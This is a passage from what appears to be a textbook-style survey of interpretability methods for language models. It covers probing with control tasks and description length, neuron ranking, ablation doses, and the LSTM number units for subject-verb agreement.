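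The investigator generates three sets of code samples. Set A contains the concept in its role, such as "for" at the start of a loop. Set B contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment, a string, or the compact expressions that Python uses to build lists. Set C is ordinary code with no particular target. In sets A and B, the investigator records each neuron's activation at the target word. Subtracting a neuron's average over B from its average over A removes what the word alone contributes, much as a control task does for a probe.

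*Convert to ordinary spreads.* A difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 and negligible for one that varies by 10. So the method uses set C to find each neuron's usual mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and converts every activation $x$ into a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0} \qquad \text{profile entry} = \bar z_A - \bar z_B$$

An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to the role exceeds its response to the word alone by twice its usual spread. Wilam calculates $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ separately for 20 kinds of position, because a neuron's usual behaviour differs, for example, between keywords and variable names and between the start and end of a prompt.

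Drawing a second batch of prompts from the same declared population gives a second profile. The distance between the two profiles is $d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$, where cos is their cosine similarity, and it serves as the unit of noise in which any other difference between profiles can be stated. Both batches use the same eight basic shapes of each construct, so $d$ captures only the noise from the shapes' surroundings. Wilam gets error margins by resampling the shapes.

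The investigator runs nine checks, two of which can stop the analysis. One shuffles the labels A and B, and the other treats two halves of the same set as if they were A and B. Neither should produce a real profile, so the profile from the real A and B has to be larger than 95 percent of the profiles these two checks produce. The other seven checks limit what the investigator may claim. For example, one measures how much the result depends on prompt length.

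One check is to run the same prompts through an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Any activation profile that appears there comes from the prompts and the architecture, not from training.

For the 31 constructs tested, the profiles were typically 10.7 times as large as the threshold from shuffled labels and 12.8 times as large as the one from split halves. Profiles from the two batches had a median cosine similarity of 0.986. The average similarity was still about 0.71 in the untrained model, so agreement between repeated measurements is not enough to show that a model has learned the concept. The size of the response distinguishes the trained models from the untrained one more clearly, since it was about 6 in the untrained model and 49 to 69 in the trained ones.

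Wilam then took the 5 percent of neurons with the largest entries as the carriers of each construct. Two batches for the "for" loop shared 87 percent of their carriers, compared with the 5 percent expected for random sets of that size. The carriers of "for" in a loop and of "for" in a list-building expression shared only about a quarter. The model also uses different tokens for the "for" that opens an indented loop and the "for" that opens an unindented one, and their carriers shared about half. So neither the word alone nor its role alone determines which neurons carry a construct. Someone who read only the top examples and wrote "responds to for loops" would have missed this.

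Removing the carriers also affected the output. This was tested on 16 constructs whose grammar dictates what comes next. Setting the carriers to zero increased the loss at those places by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing random sets of the same size, roughly the same as dividing the correct token's probability by 1.5. The increase was larger than the average for random sets in 14 of the 16 constructs.

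The profile still depends on the choice of texts. Changing the proportions of the logged factors moved it by a median of 2.3 noise units, more than twice as far as drawing new prompts did. Using fewer kinds of position changed which neurons counted as carriers. For eight statements, including "for" and "if", the surrounding code in sets A and B differed more than intended, so their profiles partly reflect the surroundings. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the corpus. Wilam's method measures the size of that change but doesn't prevent it.

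All of this comes from one model and one programming language, so using the method on English would be an extension. Python's grammar determines each word's role, but labeling roles in English requires a tagger, which sometimes makes mistakes. To test for subject number, set A could contain phrases like "The keys for the box in the cabinet" and set B phrases like "The box for the keys in the cabinet", with the activation recorded at "cabinet" in both. The two phrases use the same words and differ only in which noun is the subject. The investigator would also have to state how often the subject and the last noun differ in number. Such sentences are a minority in ordinary text, so a profile calculated at their natural rate could look quite different from one calculated with them as half the prompts.

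## Testing whether a linguistic property can be decoded from the unit

Reading examples starts from a unit and looks for a property that fits it. Probing starts from the property. The investigator picks something a linguist can label, such as whether the subject is plural, and tests whether a small classifier, the probe, can predict it from the model's activations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect sentences and label each one, for example 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one.
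2. Run the model on the sentences and record the activations at a chosen position. The model stays frozen, which means that the later steps don't change its weights.
3. Train the probe on some of the sentences.
4. Test it on other sentences, preferably with nouns that did not occur in training.
5. Compare the result with baselines.

The most common probe is logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of the activations $h_i$ and turns it into a probability:

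$$P(\text{plural}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\sum_i w_i h_i+b$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the loss, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. In the earlier example with units $h_1$ and $h_2$, weights of 1 and no constant give $z=2$ for both plural subjects and $z=-2$ for both singular ones. The probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.18 bits. The uncertainty about grammatical number was 1 bit, so the two units together carry at least 0.82 bits of information about it. Larger weights would bring this lower bound close to 1 bit. A probe that received only $h_1$ could classify at most three of the four subjects correctly.

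Step 4 needs new nouns because a probe can memorize that "keys" goes with the label 1. Baselines matter because 80 percent accuracy is unimpressive if 75 percent of the subjects are singular, since always answering "singular" would score 75 percent. Two other useful baselines are a probe on an untrained copy of the model and a probe on the word embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word before the model adds any context.

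### Ruling out the nearest noun

To test whether the model carries the subject's number forward to the verb in "The keys to the cabinet", the investigator should record the activations at "cabinet". A successful probe at "keys" would not show this, because the word itself is visibly plural.

The choice of sentences matters too, because a probe will use whatever predicts the labels. The table gives the accuracy of probes that follow four rules perfectly, assuming the subject and the last noun match in 90 percent of ordinary sentences.

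| The probe predicts | Ordinary sentences | Only mismatched sentences | All four combinations equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The last noun's number | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| The opposite of the last noun's number | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| The first noun's number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A probe trained to decode the subject's number from a unit may instead learn to predict the number of the noun nearest the verb. Ordinary sentences barely separate these two rules because the subject and the nearest noun usually have the same number. Training and testing only on sentences where the two differ, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here," prevents the probe from succeeding by predicting the nearest noun's number, but it can still succeed by predicting the opposite. Combining "key" and "keys" with "cabinet" and "cabinets" in all four ways, equally often,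 rules out both alternatives.

None of these sets excludes the fourth rule, because the subject is always the first noun. Excluding it requires sentences such as "Inside the cabinets, the key with the label", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which studies agreement in six models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 32B, includes prompts with deliberately odd word order, such as "There key near the boxes", so that word position can't determine the answer. But the subject is still the first noun in that example.

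### What the probe can learn by itself

A high probe score may mean that the activations encode the property in an easily readable form, or that the probe derived it from other information, such as the identity of each word. For example, a probe for part of speech could learn from its training labels that "keys" is a noun and "near" is a preposition. It would then need only activations that identify the word, which any network that preserves its input provides.

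*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how well a probe can memorize labels for individual words. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the set used in the real task, so "keys" might always count as a verb and "near" always as a noun. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them one word at a time. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

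They tried this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags and almost 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe learn arbitrary labels for most of the text. The probe's score of 97.3 is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout did not, although it was the most popular remedy at the time. Dropout switches off random parts of the probe during training.

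Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 on the first layer, 96.6 on the second and 96.3 on an untrained network that ran on ELMo's word embeddings, so training seemed to add almost nothing. But the selectivities were 26.0, 31.4 and 20.6 respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information about part of speech.

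If that is right, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this more directly. Replacing the trained model with a randomly initialized one substantially lowered control accuracy for all three probing methods the paper compared. So a layer can gain selectivity by making words harder to identify, without marking part of speech any better.

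Each word also has to keep the same random label every time it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, says only that a control task assigns random labels to inputs. If each occurrence of "keys" got a new random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, and every accurate probe would look selective. The control task is also impossible when all the test nouns are new, but in that case the new nouns themselves rule out memorization.

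### Measuring the effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn from the activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

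In one version, the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without any probe. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{m}\,\sum_{i\in B_j}-\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_i\mid h_i)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the size of the first block, $m$ is the number of blocks, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $B_j$. For each example $i$ in that block, the probe reads the activations $h_i$ and gives the correct label $y_i$ some probability.

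Suppose Alice wants to send the grammatical number (singular or plural) of 1,000 subjects, and sends the first 100 labels at 1 bit each. If 100 examples are enough for the probe to give every later label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is 237 bits. If a second probe guesses until it has 500 examples and only then reaches 0.9, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs five times as much data.

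The other version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The two versions gave similar results. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 on part of speech and 96.3 on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. This is understandable because a word always has the same control label, while "love" can be a noun or a verb. Yet with the variational code, the control labels took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones only 163. On the first layer, the control labels took 470 kilobits and the real ones 85.

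The variational method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. On the model's first layer, it reduced the part-of-speech probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35, but left the control probe with 272 and 260. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word embeddings with ten different probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the control task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for part of speech in all ten. Using code length therefore spares the investigator the search for a probe of the right size, which selectivity requires. Code length still depends on how the probe learns, since a different kind of probe might find the same regularity with fewer examples.

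### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Let $T$ be the property, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the activations for the whole sentence. The model computes $R$ from $S$, and computation can't add information about $T$, so $R$ carries no more of it than $S$. Now assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. Then someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so $R$ can't carry less information than $S$ either:

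$$I(T;S)\;\ge\; I(T;R)\;\ge\; I(T;S)$$

The two amounts are therefore equal. In this sense, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this before training any probe. An untrained network that gives every sentence different activations would pass the same test. (An encrypted letter also contains as much information as the original.)

The argument shows that a layer can contain information about subject number even if the model has not learned about subject number. It also shows that preferring simple probes is a mistake if the goal is to measure information. A probe's loss can only overestimate the uncertainty that remains about subject number once the activations are known, so the best available probe gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that asking whether the activations encode the structure or the probe learned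 the task is a false dichotomy. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since knowing a language includes having memorized its words.

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with Hewitt and Liang about, among other things, grammatical number. The probe with a hidden layer often mislabelled singular names ending in "-s", such as "Cara Operations", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it combined separate cues for plurals and names in a way that didn't reflect ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe still made fewer mistakes overall, so the simpler probe would mislead an investigator more often.

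The argument does not account for the limited precision of real activations. With unlimited precision, even one neuron's activation could identify the whole sentence, but a 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 values. An experiment can therefore still test whether a single neuron carries information about grammatical number. The argument also does not cover how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend ease of extraction as the better topic for future work.

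They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every context. In English, the uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits, and their best probes reduced it to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Finnish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.25 bits with BERT and 0.19 with fastText. Perfect probes would do at least as well with BERT, because its activations also identify the word, but the information was harder to extract from BERT using real probes with limited training data. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, which suggests that part of speech depends mostly on the word and is a poor test of what context adds. Subject number at "cabinet" is a better test, because in a balanced set of sentences that word carries no information about it.

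A linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as a neuron in the next layer, so if it can decode a property, the next layer could extract that property in one step. If only a large nonlinear probe can decode it, the model would need more computation to use it. Linear probes therefore seem preferable for understanding the model, even though stronger probes are better for measuring information. But ease of extraction has no agreed definition. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a probe's number of layers is a poor measure, because one hidden layer can approximate any function if it is wide enough. Code length is a better candidate. Any reported result should include the type of probe and the amount of training data.

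*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that selectivity is closer than it looks to gain, Pimentel and colleagues' measure of the information that activations provide beyond the word itself. It argues that the two have very similar errors if both use the probe's loss. The evidence is weak, however, because the rank correlations between gain and the usual accuracy-based selectivity were only 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages.

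### From layers to neurons

A probe on a whole layer doesn't show which neurons matter, but its weights offer a clue. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, joined all of BERT's layers into one list of 9,984 numbers and trained a linear probe on it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i\log P_\theta(t_i\mid w_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

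Here $t_i$ is the label of word $w_i$, and $\theta$ is the set of probe weights. The second term adds up their absolute values and pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The third adds up their squares and spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. If two neurons are exact copies, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute values, but their squares add up to 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

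Durrani and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their probe weights and retrained the probe on the highest-ranked ones. For part of speech, the probe was 95.86% accurate with 400 neurons, compared with 96.04% with all 9,984. Selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7, since a probe with fewer inputs is less able to memorize words. A more complex task, labelling each word's syntactic role, needed 1,500 neurons. These "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's output, and in a transformer there is less reason to consider them natural units than there is for MLP neurons.

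The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the activation. A neuron whose values are ten times larger needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect, so investigators should put all activations on the same scale before ranking neurons by weight.

Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, which may use at most $k$ MLP neurons, and compared their performance for different values of $k$. Choosing the best set of neurons is hard because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion sets of three. For small $k$, they used an algorithm that can find the provably best set among the neurons left after an initial filter. For larger $k$, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained the probe on those, and repeated the process.

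In the worked example, a probe with $k=1$ is 75 percent accurate on $h_1$ or $h_2$, and 100 percent accurate on $h_3$, which the model doesn't use. Without $h_3$, accuracy would rise from 75 to 100 percent between $k=1$ and $k=2$. Such a rise shows that the property is spread over several neurons, but not why. Gurnee and colleagues found three polysemantic neurons that each respond to "social security" and to many other things, but whose sum separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. They also found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for "athlete" would need several neurons because athletes play different sports. Looking at which neurons are active together helps tell these cases apart, since usually only one sport neuron is active for each athlete.

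The negative examples need as much care as the positive ones. If a search for a "politician" neuron compares politicians' names with random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general. If all the examples are names, it may find one for anything political. Similarly, an apparent neuron for plural subjects might respond to plural nouns in any role.

The best-known neuron from this line of work is the sentiment neuron. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a logistic regression on labelled reviews, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and found that one unit strongly predicted sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.3 percent of a set of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.9 percent for all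 4,096 units. The network developed this unit by learning to predict text, without any sentiment labels.

The small gap shows that the other units add little to this one, but they could still hold copies of the same information. Gurnee and colleagues note that sparse probes can miss redundant neurons for this reason, and that finding them requires removing the chosen neurons from the probe's inputs and training it again.

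### Good probes with bad rankings

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identified two problems with using probes to rank neurons. One is that researchers had usually tested a ranking with the same probe that produced it, so a good score could reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking.

To separate the effect of the probe from the effect of the neuron ranking, Antverg and Belinkov combined two probes with several rankings. One probe was linear. The other, the Gaussian probe, assumed that the activations for each label follow a bell curve, and it added neurons one at a time, choosing the most helpful at each step. Each probe produced a ranking, and a third ranking, made without a probe, sorted neurons by how much their average activation differed between labels. Antverg and Belinkov also tested the reverse of each ranking and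 a random ranking. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

In about half of these cases, one probe with a random or reversed ranking of neurons eventually did better than the other probe with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe often won because it was better at memorizing words, as its lower selectivity showed. In other cases it failed because the activations were not normally distributed. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. A fair comparison of rankings therefore tests them all with the same probe.

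The second problem is that a neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of neurons, one from a linear probe, one from a Gaussian probe and one made without a probe. They shifted the highest-ranked neurons towards their average values for a different label, such as plural instead of singular, and counted how often the model's output changed to another form of the same word. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer, the ranking without a probe changed 40 percent of words this way with 80 neurons. The linear ranking changed 23 percent with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking changed 16 percent with 140. Yet the ranking without a probe was usually the worst of the three at selecting neurons from which the property could be decoded.

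This is good evidence that the best neurons for decoding aren't always the best ones for changing the output, but weaker evidence that the third ranking finds the neurons the model uses, because the test is biased towards that ranking. The ranking picks neurons whose averages differ most between labels, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The third ranking therefore produces larger shifts with the same number of neurons. Shifting every set by the same total distance would make the comparison fairer.

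### Newer models

Several of the older findings hold in models from 2023 and 2024. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflection, which includes number and tense. In English, linear probes were 90 to 100 percent accurate at nearly every depth. Accuracy in Turkish was somewhat lower, at 80 to 90 percent. Selectivity was usually between 40 and 60 points across six languages. As on ELMo, linear probes were more selective on average than probes with a hidden layer.

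Their probes decode each word's inflection from the representation at that word's own position. The result shows that later layers still encode "keys" as plural at "keys", but it doesn't show that the subject's number can be decoded at "cabinet".

Li and Subramani also tested whether probes could identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy was high in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero at every depth. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy. However, almost every word form has only one dictionary form, so the real task, much like the control task, is a matter of memorizing words. We would therefore expect low selectivity even if a layer represented dictionary forms well.

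Decoding a property also does not show that the model uses it. Li and Subramani were very successful at shifting activations from one inflection to another, as judged by the probe's prediction, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the model's output. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to changes along the directions that a probe used, and subtracted the same measure for a control task. For part of speech in the larger model, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while the property remained easy to decode. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* found that, in the smallest Pythia model, some of the dictionary features that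 plural nouns activate do not affect the verb when changed.

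## Testing whether the model uses the unit

To find out whether the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on a unit, the investigator has to change the unit's activation while the model is running:

1. Run the model on a text such as "The keys to the cabinet", and record the unit's activation and the next-word probabilities.
2. Run it again, but overwrite the activation with a different value. The later layers then compute their results from the new value.
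3. Compare the two sets of probabilities.
4. Repeat this on many sentences, and with other units for comparison.

### Choosing the new value

The investigator can set the activation to zero, replace it with the unit's average over many texts, swap in the value from another sentence, or multiply it to amplify it. The first two are forms of ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that projects differ in which method they use. It gives one argument for swapping, which is that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that can occur.

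Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these choices on one scale. Let $a$ be the unit's activation on a sentence and $a'$ its activation on a partner sentence that differs only in the property, here the subject's number. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

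Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on "The keys to the cabinet" and 1 on "The key to the cabinet", and averages 1.5 over ordinary text. On the plural sentence, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 3, a dose of 0 sets it to 2, halfway between the plural and singular values, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, its value on the singular sentence.

| Change on "The keys to the cabinet" | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
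| None | 3 | +1 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from "The key to the cabinet" | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Doubling | 6 | +4 |

Setting this neuron to zero pushes it past its usual value for singular subjects rather than removing the information about number. For other neurons, zero is a sensible neutral value. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes one that promotes plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular forms when it is negative. The size of the change can also differ between sentences. In the worked example, setting $h_1$ to zero is a complete swap for "the dogs" but changes nothing for "the keys".

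Amplification needs the most care, because a large enough push can change almost any output. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes a calibrated version. If "is", "are", "was" and "were" together have little probability at some position, the method leaves the activations unchanged. Otherwise, it applies about the smallest push that reverses whether the singular or plural forms are more probable.

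### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of sentences in which the correct verb form is more probable than the incorrect one. Accuracy changes only when a different form becomes more probable, so it stays the same if "are" falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and "is" rises from 0.2 to 0.45. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) instead divides the probability of the incorrect form by that of the correct one. For "The doctor near the cars", the method sets a single neuron to its value on "The doctors near the cars", leaves the other neurons alone and measures how much the ratio rises.

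KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it picks up side effects that a comparison of two verb forms would miss. But a large divergence may come from a shift in tense, as in Harding's example, so it's worth also reporting a measure of verb choice.

The investigator should make the same change to many random sets of units, each with the same number of units in the same layers as the chosen set. Ideally the random units should also be about as active as the chosen ones. Tigges and colleagues found that most activations matter little, so removing a few random neurons will usually do nothing, and the chosen units can easily have a larger effect.

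Ablating with zeros and ablating with averages give broadly similar results, at least for groups of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86 between the accuracy losses from the two kinds of ablation, depending on how the neurons were chosen. In two Llama models, however, the groups chosen by one method scored 0.49 and 0.48 for necessity with zeros but only 0.36 and 0.39 with averages.

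### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if removing the unit disrupts the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when the investigator removes all the other units of its kind. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) calls these two tests "knockout" and "keep-only".

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component sufficient if giving it the activations from the partner sentence has roughly the same effect on the verb as replacing "keys" with "key" in the text. This swap tests more directly than the keep-only test whether the component carries the subject's number. The keep-only test shows that the model can do without the other units, which might also be true if the kept units had several functions.

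Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, removing either one disables it, so each is necessary but not sufficient. If C works with either one alone, each is sufficient but not necessary. In that case, someone who removed A and B one at a time would see no effect and might conclude that C depends on neither.

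### Number units in a recurrent network

Two early studies of agreement intervened on the same LSTM, which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. It has two hidden layers of 650 units each.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's activations. On the second layer's hidden activations, the probes were 90 percent accurate for sentences in which the LSTM went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 62 percent accurate for the others. The gap was already visible at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. So they paused the LSTM just after the subject and corrected its hidden activations and memory cells:

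$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

Here $E$ is the probe's error, measured against the correct grammatical number, and $\eta = 0.5$ sets the size of the correction. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the correction it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability.

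Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41, and the second is 18 more out of 369. The result is still evidence that what the probe detects at the subject affects the verb several words later, though a comparison with random corrections of the same size would strengthen that evidence.

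Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of an LSTM's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested the model on constructed sentences, with 600 for each combination of structure and grammatical number. Removing unit 776 or unit 988 had the largest effect on accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means a loss of less than 10 points.

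| Words before the verb | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy" | 100 | – | – |
| "the boys" | 100 | – | – |
| "the boy openly and deliberately" | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| "the boys openly and deliberately" | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| "the boy near the car" | 99.2 | – | – |
| "the boy near the cars" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "the boys near the car" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "the boys near the cars" | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

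On constructed sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only for plural subjects and removing unit 988 lowered it only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. On a set of real sentences, removing 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing 988 made little difference. They would have missed unit 988 if they had tested only the real sentences.

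If removing a unit causes errors on singular subjects, that by itself is weak evidence that the unit encodes singular number. Plural verb forms are more frequent in English because they are identical to the infinitive, so a model without number information will tend to produce them and make its errors on singular subjects. This bias can't explain the effect of removing unit 776, which causes errors on plural subjects. For unit 988, there is other evidence. The unit stores a value when the subject is singular and holds it until the verb, and its outgoing weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions.

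The LSTM still got short sentences right because ten other units also encode number, although they switch to the number of each new noun. Removing those ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did, across 1,000 random sets. Lakretz and colleagues also observed that units 776 and 988 almost always encoded the correct number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb. This is hard to reconcile with Giulianelli and colleagues' finding that the number information was already damaged at the subject. However, the observation about the two units was informal, and the two studies used different test sentences.

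The two number units also need a signal for when to hold their values. Lakretz and colleagues looked for one by predicting from the hidden units how many grammatical phrases were open at each word, then examining the units with the largest weights. Unit 1150 was active from the subject to the verb and then dropped sharply. It has unusually strong positive connections to the gates that keep the old values of 776 and 988, and strong negative connections to the gates that admit new ones. While it is active, the number units therefore keep the subject's number instead of updating it at "cars". However, removing 1150 alone did not have the consistent effect that removing 776 or 988 had.

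*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) later reported a similar result in a transformer. Changing a small set of directions in BERT controls which verb form it prefers. These directions encode whether the subject is singular or plural, at the subject's position at first and at the verb's position by the last layer.

### Removing a property from a whole layer

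Instead of removing a unit, an investigator can remove everything in a layer from which a probe could decode a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe and removed the directions that it used. For a single direction $w$, this means

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

In the worked example, with $w = (1, 1)$, this is the change that removes number and leaves animacy intact. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

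| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

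Probes could decode the start and end of phrases well, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt word prediction (the rank correlation was 0.085), though six cases are too few to rule out a relationship in general. The two phrase results are better evidence, since they show that an easily decoded property can be unnecessary. Prediction accuracy was so high because BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

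The large drop in the first row is weak evidence that BERT uses syntactic roles, because removing them took out 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random removal did more damage than removing either syntactic roles or the 45 parts of speech. They also tried removing only one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. Removing the 41 directions for syntactic roles left accuracy at 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for 41 random directions. So BERT does seem to use syntactic roles, but the loss attributable to them is about 15 points rather than 87.

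The kind of error is also informative. In the experiment with hidden words and 12 parts of speech, accuracy on determiners fell from 82.3 to 16.6 percent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". We would expect mistakes like these if the model had lost information about which part of speech belongs in a gap.

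*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a small test of subject-verb agreement in two-layer transformers trained on constructed sentences. Some information about sentence structure was decodable but not needed. In three training runs, blocking a single attention connection from the subject to the verb lowered accuracy by about 0.50. In another run it didn't, because some of the information passed through the other layer.

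### Groups of neurons that work together

These studies all began with a property and looked for where the model represents it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) began instead with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for groups that repeatedly matter together and only then asked what each group does.

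They first estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the prediction on 10 million prompts. If $h$ is the neuron's activation at the last token and $\hat y$ is the token the model considers most probable, the score is

$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial h}\right|$$

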